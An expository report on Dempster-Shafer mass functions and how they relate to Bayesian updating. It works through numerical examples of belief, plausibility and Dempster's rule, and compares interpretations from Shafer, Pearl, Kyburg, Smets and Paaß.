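# Dempster-Shafer Mass Functions and Bayesian Updating

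## Mass functions, Bayesian networks and the question between them

Dempster-Shafer theory (also called evidence theory or the theory of belief functions) is a mathematical framework for reasoning from uncertain and incomplete evidence. Its basic object is the mass function, which divides one unit of belief among sets of possibilities rather than among single possibilities, as a probability distribution does. A detective whose only witness saw "a man" can place belief on the set {Peter, John} without deciding how to split it between them. The statistician Arthur Dempster worked out the mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book.

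Bayesian probability is the older and more common framework. It gives each individual possibility a probability from the outset and uses Bayes' theorem to revise those probabilities as evidence comes in. Evidence in Dempster and Shafer's format must be translated before it can be used in a Bayesian model. Researchers have proposed several translations, and they do not all give the same result.

### Expert systems and their numbers

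Translation began to matter in practice with expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and applied them to new cases. Rules in medicine or geology have exceptions, so designers attached numbers to them and needed a way to carry those numbers through long chains of rules. They disagreed over whether probability was the right method. It required a figure for every possibility, and specialists often could not supply these figures or supplied ones that contradicted each other.

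MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics, used its own scale of "certainty factors". In *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1984), Gordon and Shortliffe called certainty factors ad hoc. They also objected to probability because P(h) = 1 − P(not h), so any belief not given to a diagnosis must go to its negation. They thought that in many situations partial support for a diagnosis should not count as partial evidence against it.

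Gordon and Shortliffe also gave a laboratory example, in which a smear showing gram-negative organisms (a class of bacteria identified by a staining test) narrows the possible culprits to a subset without indicating which member is responsible. A Bayesian who spreads the probability evenly over the subset ends up with the same numbers as one who has positive grounds for thinking the members equally likely. A mass function represents the two cases differently. For example, a patient's jaundice might be caused by hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstone or pancreatic cancer. If a finding supports a cause inside the liver to degree 0.6, the physician puts 0.6 on {hepatitis, cirrhosis} and the remaining 0.4 on the set of all four causes. Gordon and Shortliffe had not yet built any of this into MYCIN, but they thought the program well suited to it.

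According to Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Dempster was trying to rescue R. A. Fisher's idea of getting from data to probabilities for an unknown quantity without assuming any probabilities beforehand. This led to Dempster's articles on "upper and lower probabilities", the central one from 1967. Shafer began studying these articles intensively in 1971 as a doctoral student and asked why the same calculus could not be applied to non-statistical evidence. He renamed the lower probabilities "degrees of belief" and published *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* in 1976.

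For five years almost nobody else took up the theory. Then, at an artificial intelligence conference in Vancouver in August 1981, three papers by Californian researchers recommended it for reasoning under uncertainty. One, by Jeff Barnett, named it Dempster-Shafer theory. Another, by Leonard Friedman, proposed it for the systems MYCIN and PROSPECTOR. The researchers had all heard about Shafer's book from John Lowrance, who had toured the Californian laboratories with a job talk the year before. *A new approach to updating beliefs* (Fagin and Halpern, 2013), a 1990 conference paper that went online in 2013, described the approach as quite popular in expert systems. Its next paragraph cites nine works on the counterintuitive results that the approach's updating rule can give.

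### Mass, belief and plausibility

An analysis starts with a finite list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. This list is called the frame, and its members are called worlds. Choosing the frame is a modelling decision, and it can go wrong. Denœux (2021) remarks in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions* that many industrial disasters happen because nobody had foreseen the scenario.

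A mass function m assigns a non-negative number to every non-empty set of worlds, and the numbers sum to 1. Some authors allow mass on the empty set to measure contradiction, but this report does not. A set with positive mass is called a focal set. The mass m(A) is the share of belief assigned to A as a whole and not to any smaller part of it.

A small example comes from Paaß (2013), in *Second Order Probabilities for Uncertain and Conflicting Evidence*, another paper of 1990 with a later online date. The frame has three worlds, W1, W2 and W3, and the mass function has four focal sets:

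- m({W1}) = 0.3
- m({W3}) = 0.1
- m({W2, W3}) = 0.4
- m({W1, W2, W3}) = 0.2

The belief assigned to "W2 or W3" is 0.4, without favoring either, and the remaining 0.2 goes to the whole frame, which represents no commitment.

Two numbers then describe the standing of any set A. Its belief is the total mass on sets that lie inside A:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B), over all non-empty B ⊆ A.

Its plausibility is the total mass on sets that overlap A:

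Pl(A) = Σ m(B), over all B with B ∩ A ≠ ∅.

Every focal set either overlaps A or lies outside it, so Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A). The only focal set inside {W1} is {W1} itself, so W1 has belief 0.3. The whole frame also overlaps {W1}, which raises its plausibility to 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. No focal set lies inside {W2}, so W2 has belief 0, but its plausibility is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. W3 has belief 0.1 and plausibility 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.7. The full list follows.

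| Set | Mass | Bel | Pl |
|---|---|---|---|
| {W1} | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| {W2} | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| {W3} | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| {W1, W2} | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| {W1, W3} | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| {W2, W3} | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| {W1, W2, W3} | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

Unlike a probability, the belief in a set can exceed the sum of the beliefs in its members. W2 and W3 have beliefs of 0 and 0.1, but the set of both has a belief of 0.5, because it also includes the mass of 0.4 assigned to the pair and not to either member alone. In *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians*, Dempster (2007) prefers to read each line as three probabilities that sum to 1: one for the assertion, one against it and one for "don't know". For W2 they are 0, 0.4 and 0.6.

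The belief column alone determines the masses. For example, m({W2, W3}) is the belief in the pair minus the beliefs in its two members, 0.5 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.4. In general, m(A) = Σ (−1)^(|A|−|B|) Bel(B), summed over all B ⊆ A, where |A| is the number of worlds in A. Any one of the masses, beliefs or plausibilities determines the other two.

The contour function keeps less information, only the plausibility of each single world. In the example these plausibilities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, which sum to 1.8 and so are not a probability distribution. Different mass functions can have the same contour function. Assigning 0.3 to {W1, W2}, 0.2 to {W1, W3}, 0.3 to {W2, W3} and 0.2 to {W3} gives the same plausibilities, but the belief in W1 is 0 instead of 0.3.

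At one extreme, the vacuous mass function puts all its mass on the whole frame, so each world has belief 0 and plausibility 1. It represents the absence of evidence, whereas assigning one third to each world means treating the worlds as equally probable. At the other extreme, a mass function whose focal sets are all single worlds is an ordinary probability distribution, and belief and plausibility coincide.

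The cases in between also have a direct link to probability. Dividing each mass among the worlds of its set, in any proportions, gives a probability distribution that lies between Bel and Pl for every set, and every distribution that lies between them arises in this way. These are the compatible distributions. In the example, the 0.4 might go entirely to W2, entirely to W3, or half to each, and the 0.2 can be divided among all three worlds. The compatible distributions therefore include (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.3, 0, 0.7). Bel(A) is the lowest probability that any compatible distribution gives to A, and Pl(A) is the highest. The pignistic transform gives the compatible distribution that divides each mass equally, which here is about 0.367 for W1, 0.267 for W2 and 0.367 for W3.

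### Dempster's rule

When two items of evidence bear on the same question, Dempster's rule merges their mass functions m₁ and m₂ into one. Pair every focal set of one with every focal set of the other, multiply the two masses, and give the product to the intersection of the two sets. Some pairs may have no world in common. Discard their products and rescale the rest so that they sum to 1 again:

(m₁ ⊕ m₂)(A) = [1 / (1 − κ)] Σ m₁(B) m₂(C), over all pairs with B ∩ C = A,

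where κ, the degree of conflict, is the total of the discarded products.

Suppose a second source supports "W1 or W2" to degree 0.5 and leaves the other 0.5 on the whole frame. Combining it with the example gives eight products.

| | {W1, W2}: 0.5 | whole frame: 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| {W1}: 0.3 | {W1}: 0.15 | {W1}: 0.15 |
| {W3}: 0.1 | empty: 0.05 | {W3}: 0.05 |
| {W2, W3}: 0.4 | {W2}: 0.20 | {W2, W3}: 0.20 |
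| whole frame: 0.2 | {W1, W2}: 0.10 | whole frame: 0.10 |

The conflict is 0.05, so dividing every other product by 0.95 gives the new masses, which are about 0.316 on {W1}, 0.211 on {W2}, 0.053 on {W3}, 0.105 on {W1, W2}, 0.211 on {W2, W3} and 0.105 on the whole frame. W2 had no belief of its own before but now has 0.211, because one source put mass on {W2, W3}, the other put mass on {W1, W2}, and W2 is the only element the two sets share.

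Mass functions can be combined in any order, and combining with a vacuous one changes nothing. Their contour functions multiply world by world, up to the rescaling. Here (0.5, 0.6, 0.7) times (1, 1, 0.5) gives (0.5, 0.6, 0.35), and dividing by 0.95 gives the new plausibilities. Someone who only wants to know which world is most plausible can therefore work with the contour functions alone, which avoids handling the more than a million non-empty subsets of a frame of twenty worlds.

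The rule requires the two items to be independent, or, as Shafer put it in 1976, to rest on "entirely distinct bodies of evidence". Combining the example with itself, as if one expert's opinion were mistaken for two, lowers the mass on the whole frame from 0.2 to about 0.06 even though there is no new evidence. A high degree of conflict can also be a warning. Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to the theory of belief functions*, treats it as a measure of how far the assumptions behind the combination, independence and reliable sources, fail to hold.

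Dempster conditioning is the special case of Dempster's rule in which one item of evidence establishes with certainty that the truth lies in some set B. Each focal set shrinks to its part inside B, and the resulting plausibility is Pl(A | B) = Pl(A ∩ B) / Pl(B). In the example, ruling out W3 removes the 0.1 on {W3}, moves the 0.4 on {W2, W3} to {W2}, and moves the 0.2 on the whole frame to {W1, W2}. Dividing by the remaining 0.9 gives masses of 0.333 on {W1}, 0.444 on {W2} and 0.222 on {W1, W2}. When m is an ordinary probability distribution, the formula is the textbook definition of conditional probability, and in this sense Dempster and Shafer could present their calculus as a generalisation of Bayesian reasoning.

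### Bayes' theorem and Bayesian networks

A Bayesian analysis needs two ingredients. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. Bayes' theorem multiplies them and rescales:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / Σ P(E | H′) P(H′), over all hypotheses H′.

The result is the posterior. Because of the rescaling, only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so 0.8 and 0.4 have the same effect as 2 and 1.

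A Bayesian network organises many such calculations. It consists of nodes, one for each uncertain quantity, and arrows between them that cannot form a loop. Each node has a table of its probabilities given the nodes that point to it, and together the tables fix one probability distribution over the whole network. In a toy three-node network with invented figures, arrows run from "gallstone" to "pain" and from "gallstone" to "positive scan". A patient has a gallstone with probability 0.2. Pain occurs with probability 0.8 if there is a stone and 0.3 if there is none. The scan is positive with probability 0.9 if there is a stone and 0.1 if there is none. Before any observation, the chance of a positive scan is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

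Now the patient reports pain. Bayes' theorem raises the probability of a gallstone to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.24) = 0.4. The probability of a positive scan therefore rises to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. No arrow joins pain and scan, and neither causes the other. The update runs against the arrow from gallstone to pain, then along the arrow from gallstone to scan.

Expert systems were seldom so tidy. Their inference networks, in which uncertain rules link propositions, could contain loops, and the experts' figures could be incoherent. A doctor might say that half of all patients have pain, that 80 per cent of those with pain have a fever, and that 30 per cent of all patients have a fever. But the first two figures imply that at least 40 per cent of all patients have a fever. Paaß pointed out that an updating method that takes every figure as exact cannot work in this situation, because no probability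 distribution satisfies them all.

Evidence can also be uncertain, and Bayesians have two standard ways to handle this. Virtual evidence attaches a likelihood vector to a node, with one number for each state. Suppose a nurse half hears the patient's answer, and what she heard is three times as probable if the patient is in pain as if not, so the vector is (3, 1). The prior probability of pain is 0.4, so the posterior is 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6), or two thirds, and the probability of a gallstone rises from 0.2 to about 0.29.

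With Jeffrey's rule, someone instead states the new probability of pain directly, say 0.7, and the probabilities conditional on pain and on no pain stay the same. The probability of a gallstone is 0.4 with pain and 0.067 without, so its new overall probability is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.067 = 0.30. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed the rule under the name "probability kinematics", and Shafer showed in 1981 that it too is a special case of Dempster's rule.

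The two devices take different inputs, which are easy to confuse. If the prior probability of pain had been 0.1, the nurse's vector would have raised it only to 0.25, whereas a stated probability of 0.7 stays 0.7 whatever the prior. Anyone entering a mass function at a node has to decide which kind of input the masses resemble, if either.

### Two versions of the question

Suppose a Bayesian model contains a variable with the states W1, W2 and W3, and someone supplies the mass function 0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 for it. Is there an input to Bayes' theorem with the same information? If so, does the updated model agree with the result of Dempster's rule?

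The reply depends on what the mass function describes. It may give information about an unknown probability distribution. For example, W1, W2 and W3 might be diseases with definite but unmeasured frequencies in a population, or an expert might have probabilities for them and have disclosed them only in part. The unknown is then a triple of numbers, and a Bayesian needs a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over such triples. Paaß based his translation on this reading and treated the mass function as a noisy measurement of the unknown triple.

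Alternatively, the mass function may be evidence about which world is actual. There is one patient with one disease, no frequency is involved, and the masses record how far some testimony or test narrows the possibilities. A Bayesian then needs a likelihood for each of the three worlds, which is harder to supply than it sounds. *Belief in Belief Functions* (Laskey 2013, originally a 1987 paper) explains that a belief function differs from a Bayesian model because its user does not condition on the parts of the evidence that have no specified probabilities. Bayes' theorem requires those probabilities to compute the likelihoods.

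Halpern and Fagin (1990), in *Two Views of Belief*, made the same distinction between belief as generalized probability and belief as evidence, and attributed many of the reported problems with belief functions to confusing the two. Dempster has rejected the idea that a true probability lies somewhere between Bel and Pl, writing that true probabilities "nowhere appear in the theory".

The two versions have different answers in the running example. If an analyst starts with one third on each world and treats the mass function as evidence, Dempster's rule multiplies the prior by the contour function, (0.5, 0.6, 0.7). Because the prior is uniform, dividing the contour function by its sum of 1.8 gives the posterior probabilities, about 0.278, 0.333 and 0.389. If the same mass function is information about an unknown distribution, this result is impossible, because every compatible distribution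 gives W1 at least 0.3. An analyst who started with 0.01 on W1 and treated the mass function as evidence would end up below 0.01. On the evidence reading, 0.3 measures the support that one item of evidence gives to W1, and the prior or other evidence can outweigh it, so the posterior can fall below 0.3. Which calculation is right for a given mass function depends on what the person who wrote down 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 meant by them.

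## What the numbers in a mass function mean

A mass of 0.4 on {W2, W3} could mean any of four things. It could be probability divided between W2 and W3 in unknown shares, the chance that an ambiguous message meant "W2 or W3", the chance that the evidence proves "W2 or W3" and nothing more exact, or an amount of belief with no underlying chance. Mass, belief and plausibility follow the same arithmetic under all four interpretations, so it is easy to leave the choice open. The choice becomes important once someone wants to revise the numbers or use them in a Bayesian analysis.

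### Bounds on an unknown probability

Dempster's phrase "upper and lower probabilities" suggests the simplest interpretation, that W2 has an unknown probability between 0 and 0.6. Dempster has disowned this interpretation, but many researchers adopted it. The philosopher Henry Kyburg gave it a precise form in *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Evidential Updating* (1987). He proved that the probability distributions compatible with any mass function form a closed convex set (convex means that any weighted average of two members is also a member) and that the beliefs are the lower limits of the probabilities in that set.

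To prove this, we list the worlds in any order and give each mass to the member of its focal set that comes first. In the running example, with the order W1, W2, W3, the 0.4 goes to W2 and the 0.2 to W1, so the distribution is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Any set A receives at least the masses of the focal sets inside it, so its probability is at least Bel(A). If the members of A come last, the two are equal, because the mass of every focal set that extends outside A then goes to a world outside A. With W2 last, the distribution is (0.5, 0, 0.5), and W2 has probability 0, the same as its belief.

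The converse fails, since some convex sets of distributions match no mass function. Kyburg gives an example from Teddy Seidenfeld, a game with two versions. One is two tosses of a fair coin. The other is two tosses of a coin drawn from a bag in which 40 per cent of the coins have two heads and 60 per cent have two tails. The proportion of the two versions is unknown. Let A be heads on the first toss and B tails on the second. The lowest possible probability of A is 0.4, when only the bag version is played, and that of B is 0.5, when only the fair coin version is played. The lowest possible probability of both together is 0, because a coin from the bag lands the same way both times.

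In any belief function, Bel(A or B) must be at least Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A and B), because every mass inside A or inside B also lies inside "A or B". Here that sum is 0.9, but the probability of "A or B" is only 0.75 if the game always uses the fair coin. A mass function that reproduced all the lower bounds would need a mass of −0.15 on every set of three outcomes.

A closed convex set whose lower bounds satisfy this inequality for every pair of sets may still have no mass function, contrary to Kyburg's second theorem. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, gives a smaller example that he took from Norman Dalkey. Exactly one of three events will happen, and all anyone knows is that none has a probability above 1/2. Each event alone could have probability 0, but any two of them have a combined probability of at least 1/2, so each of the three pairs needs a mass of 1/2. Those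 masses add up to 1.5, and the whole frame would need a mass of −1/2 to bring the total back to 1. Every two sets in this example satisfy Kyburg's inequality. For instance, {E1, E2} and {E2, E3} give 1 ≥ 1/2 + 1/2 − 0. But a belief function must also satisfy a similar inequality for three or more sets at a time, and the three pairs violate it.

Pearl, a computer scientist who had done much to develop Bayesian networks, conceded that people seldom know limits so exactly. He also gave more ordinary examples. Suppose two events each have probability 1/2 and nobody knows how they are related. Any one of the four combinations might have probability 0, so none of them can be given any mass. Then "the first happens", "the first does not", "the second happens" and "the second does not" each need a mass of 1/2. These add up to 2, but masses must sum to 1.

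Medical textbooks give conditional probabilities without a prior, and these cause the same trouble. As a numerical example of Pearl's general formula, suppose a test comes back negative for 30 per cent of ill patients and 80 per cent of healthy ones, and nobody knows how common the illness is. Then at least 0.3 of all results are negative, and the test is right at least 0.7 of the time. No single combination, such as "ill and negative", has a guaranteed minimum share above zero. A mass function that matched these minimums would therefore have to put 0.3 on "negative" and 0.7 on "the test is right". Both sets lie inside "ill or negative", so the belief in "ill or negative" would be 1, but its probability is only 0.8 if nobody is ill.

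These examples show limits on what a mass function can express, but they don't count against the mass functions people do write down. A worse problem appears when a second item of evidence arrives. In the previous section's example, a second source supported "W1 or W2" to degree 0.5, and Dempster's rule lowered the belief in W3 from 0.1 to 0.053. If 0.1 is a lower bound on an unknown probability, learning more about that probability cannot lower the bound. The rule also raised the belief in W2 from 0 to 0.211, although the distribution (0.5, 0, 0.5) satisfies both sources' bounds and gives W2 probability 0. Someone with two sets of bounds on one unknown distribution should keep the distributions that satisfy both. Pearl concluded that the relation between the original families of distributions and the one Dempster's rule produces has no natural explanation. Kyburg himself showed that the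 rule can give narrower intervals than Bayesian conditioning of every distribution in the set.

Writers also disagree about where bounds would come from. Kyburg derived them from statistics, since a sample yields a confidence interval for a frequency, and the interval translates directly into limits. Shafer objected in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992) that a sample gives estimates, confidence intervals, tests and posterior distributions, but never the knowledge that the true distribution belongs to a particular family. They differ over whether one may treat a 95 per cent interval as if it were certain to contain the true frequency. Practitioners often do, and for many purposes this is harmless, but it adds an assumption that the sample does not supply.

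### The witness and the coded message

Shafer introduced the name "belief function" in 1976 to stop people from taking Dempster's lower probabilities for bounds. He explains the numbers with the example of a witness, Betty, who tells him that a tree has fallen on his car. In his experience, 90 per cent of witnesses like Betty are reliable. If she is reliable, a tree fell on the car. If she is not, her statement has no bearing on whether one did. So he assigns a mass of 0.9 to {fell} and 0.1 to {fell, did not fall}. His belief that a tree fell is 0.9, and his belief that none did is 0.

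The 0.9 is an ordinary frequency of reliable witnesses, not of fallen trees, and the earlier witnesses may never have mentioned a tree. Shafer calls the link between the state of the witness and the answers that remain possible a "compatibility relation". He calls Betty's "transitory" because it exists only through what she happened to say this time. The numbers 0.9 and 1 are therefore not bounds on an unknown frequency of fallen trees. Shafer calls the compatible distributions "a purely mathematical construct, with no conceptual significance".

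More complicated mass functions need a more complicated story, the randomly coded message. Betty knows the true answer and picks a set of possible answers that contains it. She gives the set to Sally, who picks a code at random, encodes Betty's message and sends it on. The receiver knows the list of codes and the probability of each, but not which one Sally used, and so decodes the message with every code in turn. For the running example there might be four codes:

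- The code with probability 0.3 turns the message into "W1".
- The code with probability 0.1 turns it into "W3".
- The code with probability 0.4 turns it into "W2 or W3".
- The code with probability 0.2 turns it into "W1, W2 or W3".

The mass of 0.4 is the probability that Sally used a code under which the message means "W2 or W3". Chance determines what the message means, but not which world is true.

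In this story, the rescaling step in Dempster's rule is Bayesian conditioning applied to codes. Suppose a second message comes through a second, independently chosen code, and that it reads "W1 or W2" under a code of probability 0.5 and is uninformative under another. Because the codes are independent, the probability of any pair is the product of their probabilities. The first message's "W3" contradicts the second's "W1 or W2", but both messages are true, so Sally cannot have used that pair of codes. The pair had probability 0.05, so conditioning removes it and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.95. Treating the rescaling as conditioning assumes that the senders choose their messages without knowing the codes. A sender who knew them could pick a true message that decoded into falsehoods most of the time.

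Shafer answers the objection that nobody receives evidence in random codes with a general view of probability that he calls constructive. He argues that probability theory describes one special situation, a game of chance with known long-run frequencies, in which frequencies, fair betting rates and reasonable degrees of belief coincide. This situation is rare outside gambling. Elsewhere, a person who uses probability compares the evidence with such a game: "We do not find probabilities ready-made. We construct them." A Bayesian compares the evidence with a game in which chance selects the truth, while someone who uses belief functions compares it with a game in which chance selects the meaning of a message. Neither comparison is right or wrong in itself, and the choice depends on which game is closer to the evidence.

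On this view, the Bayesian faces similar problems. Pearl might guess the burglary rate for Los Angeles, but it is not obvious how relevant that rate is to his own house on a particular sunny afternoon. The Bayesian must also decide which evidence goes into the prior and which to condition on, often after seeing all of it.

One objection is that keeping Betty's reliability at 0.9 after she has spoken ignores how likely her claim was. Laskey examined these canonical examples in detail and gave two examples that lead to identical belief functions but different Bayesian probability distributions. To convert Betty's testimony into a likelihood, a Bayesian has to ask how often an unreliable witness would say such a thing, and the story doesn't include that figure. Shafer would reply that nobody has it. In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl objected instead to the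 word "transitory". Even Betty's case has a permanent component, since "unreliable" stays compatible with a fallen tree whatever she says. He saw no practical test for which compatibility relations are transitory, yet Shafer's advice on when to apply Dempster's rule depended on the distinction.

### The probability that the evidence proves something

Pearl preferred to explain these numbers in terms of logic. There are several possible lists of axioms, each with a probability, and the probabilities sum to 1. The belief in a proposition is the ordinary probability that it can be proved, which is the total probability of the lists from which it follows. In the running example, the list with probability 0.4 contains "W2 or W3" and nothing stronger. W2 has belief 0 because no list proves it. Dempster's rule gives the probability that two items of evidence together prove a proposition, given that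 they do not contradict each other.

Enrique Ruspini of SRI International had worked out a similar interpretation in 1987, using knowledge instead of proof. An observer may know that p is true, know that it is false, or know neither, and the probabilities of these three cases sum to 1. The belief in p is the probability of knowing p. Denœux's *Theory of belief functions* similarly describes the mass of a set as the probability of knowing only that the truth lies in that set. In his version of the witness who saw "a man", the witness is drunk 20 per cent of the time, so with probability 0.2 we know nothing.

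Dempster conditioning is the right model of learning a new fact q. It adds q to every list of axioms and looks at what follows from the longer lists. Smets pointed out that this is different from the probability of knowing p given that one knows q, which is Bel(p and q) / Bel(q). That formula keeps only the cases in which the old evidence had already proved q. In the running example, let q be "W1 or W2". Its belief is 0.3, all from the mass on {W1}, so the formula gives W1 a belief of 1, while Dempster conditioning gives 0.333.

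Pearl's main complaint, which he made against his own interpretation as much as Shafer's, is that it is unclear why anyone would want the probability of a proof. An engineer with a broken circuit wants to know how probable it is that a given component is faulty, but a belief function gives the probability that the component must be faulty because nothing else could explain the failure. Suppose one of three components, W1, W2 and W3, has failed. A technician who replaces parts in order of belief starts with W1, which has the highest belief, 0.3. But under one compatible distribution, (0.3, 0, 0.7), W3 is more than twice as likely to be faulty.

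He did find problems in which necessity is what matters. The manager of a building project may want the probability that shortages will force a design change, rather than the probability that someone will choose one. But Dempster's rule is not justified there, because a contradiction means that nobody can meet the schedule. That could happen, so one cannot rule it out and rescale. In diagnosis the contradictions are impossible, but nobody wants the probability that a diagnosis can be proved. The only case he could find that justified both the rule and an interest in necessity was a question asked years later about how probable it was that the manager had no choice.

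Ruspini, John Lowrance and Thomas Strat replied that probabilities of proof are sometimes the best information an analyst has. They imagined a statistician who watches many cases with the same kind of evidence and records how often the evidence proves a proposition, but not how often the proposition is true. For that statistician, the belief in A is a measurable frequency and a lower bound on the frequency of A. Pearl answered that analysts usually know other things, such as which events are independent, that no probability of proof can express. He also thought they had measurement backwards, since people measure how often things are true, and theorists calculate the probability of a proof afterwards. Shafer called the statistician quirky, but his deeper objection was that the example still depended on a frequency of fallen trees, and he thought there was none in Betty's case ("There is no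 P(A)").

How good the reply is depends on whether anyone ever learns the truth. In repair work, someone eventually opens the device and finds which component failed. Records of these failures soon accumulate, and a statistician who ignored them would discard useful data. For unsolved murders and old intelligence reports, there may be records of how reliable the sources are but not of the correct answers.

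A recent model contains both probabilities, the one Pearl wanted and the one that belief functions supply. Bjorndahl (2025), in *A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation*, starts with an ordinary prior over worlds and lets the meaning of a statement vary from world to world. A friend looks at a fair coin and reports "heads". The friend is accurate with probability 0.6, says "heads" regardless with probability 0.2, and says "tails" regardless with probability 0.2. After the report three possibilities are left:

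| Possibility | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| heads, accurate friend | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| heads, friend who always says "heads" | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| tails, friend who always says "heads" | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The probability of heads is 0.8, but the probability that the report, correctly interpreted, entails heads is 0.6, because the report entails heads only if the friend is accurate. Bjorndahl proves that probabilities of the second kind always form a belief function, and that the belief never exceeds the posterior probability.

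The construction puts belief functions inside an ordinary Bayesian model, but it makes the belief depend on the prior for the coin, which Shafer would reject. If the coin landed heads nine times in ten, the report would make it more probable that the friend is accurate, and the belief in heads would rise from 0.6 to about 0.73. Combination also changes. Each interpretation belongs to a particular world, so Bjorndahl intersects the interpretations of two statements only within the same world, whereas Dempster's rule would intersect every pair. If the friend says "heads" again in the same mood, the belief stays at 0.6. Dempster's rule would raise it to 0.84 if it were applied to the two reports as if they were independent.

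### Belief with no probability behind it

In *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, Smets (2000) interprets masses without assuming any underlying probability distribution, known or unknown. In this model, a mass is the part of a person's belief that supports a set but, for lack of better information, does not support any proper subset of it.

In Smets's example, a murder witness with reliability 0.7 says the killer was a man. Before the testimony, a man and a woman seemed equally likely. A Bayesian calculates 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 for a man, but Smets gives 0.7. He thinks the other 0.15 would be relevant only if the killer had been drawn at random from a population that is half male, which did not happen. There are two male suspects, Phil and Tom, so the 0.7 is assigned to the pair. If Phil turns out to be innocent, the whole 0.7 transfers to Tom, which is why Smets's model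 is called the transferable belief model.

The argument for representing ignorance by a vacuous mass function starts with three sheets of paper, labelled A, B and C. Each carries a proposition, exactly one of which is true, and you have read none of them. By symmetry, each proposition deserves the same belief, α. You also have no more reason to believe "C" than "A or B", so "A or B" deserves α as well. But a belief function gives "A or B" a belief of at least 2α, so α must be 0. No probability distribution can meet these conditions, since α would have to be both 1/3 and 2/3. A Bayesian will deny that "A or B" deserves only as much belief as "C", and much of the disagreement about how to represent ignorance concerns that premise.

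Smets justifies the rules with formal requirements instead of codes or proofs. An update may move the mass on a set only to its subsets. Conditioning must give the excluded worlds zero plausibility and otherwise commit the person to as little as possible. The order of updates must not matter. Together these requirements lead to Dempster's rules, except that Smets does not rescale and leaves conflicting mass on the empty set.

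The requirements justify the rules but do not explain where the 0.7 came from, which is the weak point of Smets's position. Shafer argued that users need standard examples to compare with real evidence, and observed that Smets sometimes fell back on known frequencies as examples. The witness's reliability certainly looks like a frequency. Pearl objected more harshly that if belief functions need not account for any information that has a probabilistic interpretation, they need not account for most of what people know. On Smets's view, someone who hopes to use a mass function in a Bayesian model cannot do so by recovering an underlying distribution, because there is none. Probabilities enter only when a decision is made, through the pignistic transform.

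### Updating a belief and combining evidence

Smets complained that the single label "Dempster-Shafer theory" hid the differences between models and caused many of the errors in the literature. Halpern and Fagin's *Two Views of Belief*, in its 1992 journal version, classifies interpretations of the numbers by which operations on them make sense.

A belief function can be a generalised probability. Suppose a laboratory has found that W1 occurs 30 per cent of the time, but its test cannot separate W2 from W3, so it knows only that one or the other occurs 70 per cent of the time. If the probability of a set is unknown, the best lower limit is the probability of the largest set inside it whose probability is known. Mathematicians call this limit the inner measure. It is 0 for W2 and 0.7 for "W2 or W3". These limits form a belief function, and it makes sense to update it on new information as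 one would update a probability.

A belief function can instead represent evidence. Halpern and Fagin treat evidence as a mapping from a person's probabilities before it arrived to their probabilities afterwards. Evidence in this sense can be combined with other evidence but not updated, because it is not itself an opinion. On their account, Dempster's rule makes sense only for combining evidence. The fall in the belief in W3 from 0.1 to 0.053 was absurd when belief was a lower bound on an unknown probability, but it is unsurprising here. Part of the second source's support excludes W3, which weakens the combined support for it.

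Pearl, a critic of belief functions, drew a similar division. He thought they were well suited to describing items of evidence but poorly suited to representing general knowledge. In his view, pooling evidence by Dempster's rule was useful only if the result was then used to update an ordinary probability distribution or a body of established facts. A Bayesian can use a mass function that records evidence in this way, because a likelihood also maps priors to posteriors, but someone must first work out which likelihood the mass function corresponds to.

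## A mass function as a noisy measurement of a probability distribution

The likelihood is easiest to find when the mass function describes an unknown probability distribution, such as the frequencies of three diseases in a population. For each candidate distribution, the investigator estimates how probable the reported masses would be if that distribution were true. Paaß based a general method on this approach for expert systems whose figures contradict one another. He covered mass functions in one short section near the end of his paper.

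### Experts as measuring instruments

Suppose a problem involves k yes-or-no propositions. Each combination of answers is a world, so there are 2^k worlds, and the unknown p lists the probability of each. An expert who says "30 per cent of patients have a fever" has given a reading of one feature of p, and the reading may be off, as a thermometer's may be. A separate person, the investigator, has to make sense of all the readings. The investigator supplies a measurement distribution, P(report | p), which gives the probability of every possible report for every possible p, and a prior P(p). Bayes' theorem then gives a second-order distribution:

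P(p | reports) ∝ P(report 1 | p) × P(report 2 | p) × … × P(p).

Multiplying the terms assumes that the experts err independently. If two of them learned their figures from the same records, the investigator has to model the dependence between their errors.

A report can concern a probability, a conditional probability, an odds ratio or an answer to a question such as "Is p(A) at least 0.8?". For the question, the investigator needs only two numbers, the chance of a "yes" if p(A) really is at least 0.8 and the chance of a "yes" if it is not. For a plain probability, Paaß suggests imagining that the expert remembers n cases and reports the share x in which the proposition held. If π is the proposition's true probability under p, the likelihood is binomial:

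P(x | p) ∝ π^(nx) × (1 − π)^(n(1−x)).

His paper has a plus sign between the two factors, which must be a misprint. With n = 10 and x = 0.7, the sum would be about 0.11 at π = 0.7 and 1 at π = 1, so a reading of 0.7 would favor π = 1 over π = 0.7.

The number n measures how much the investigator trusts the expert. A reading of 0.7 that is accurate to within 0.1 in 90 per cent of cases corresponds to about 57 remembered cases. If it is accurate only to within 0.2 in 90 per cent of cases, it corresponds to about 14.

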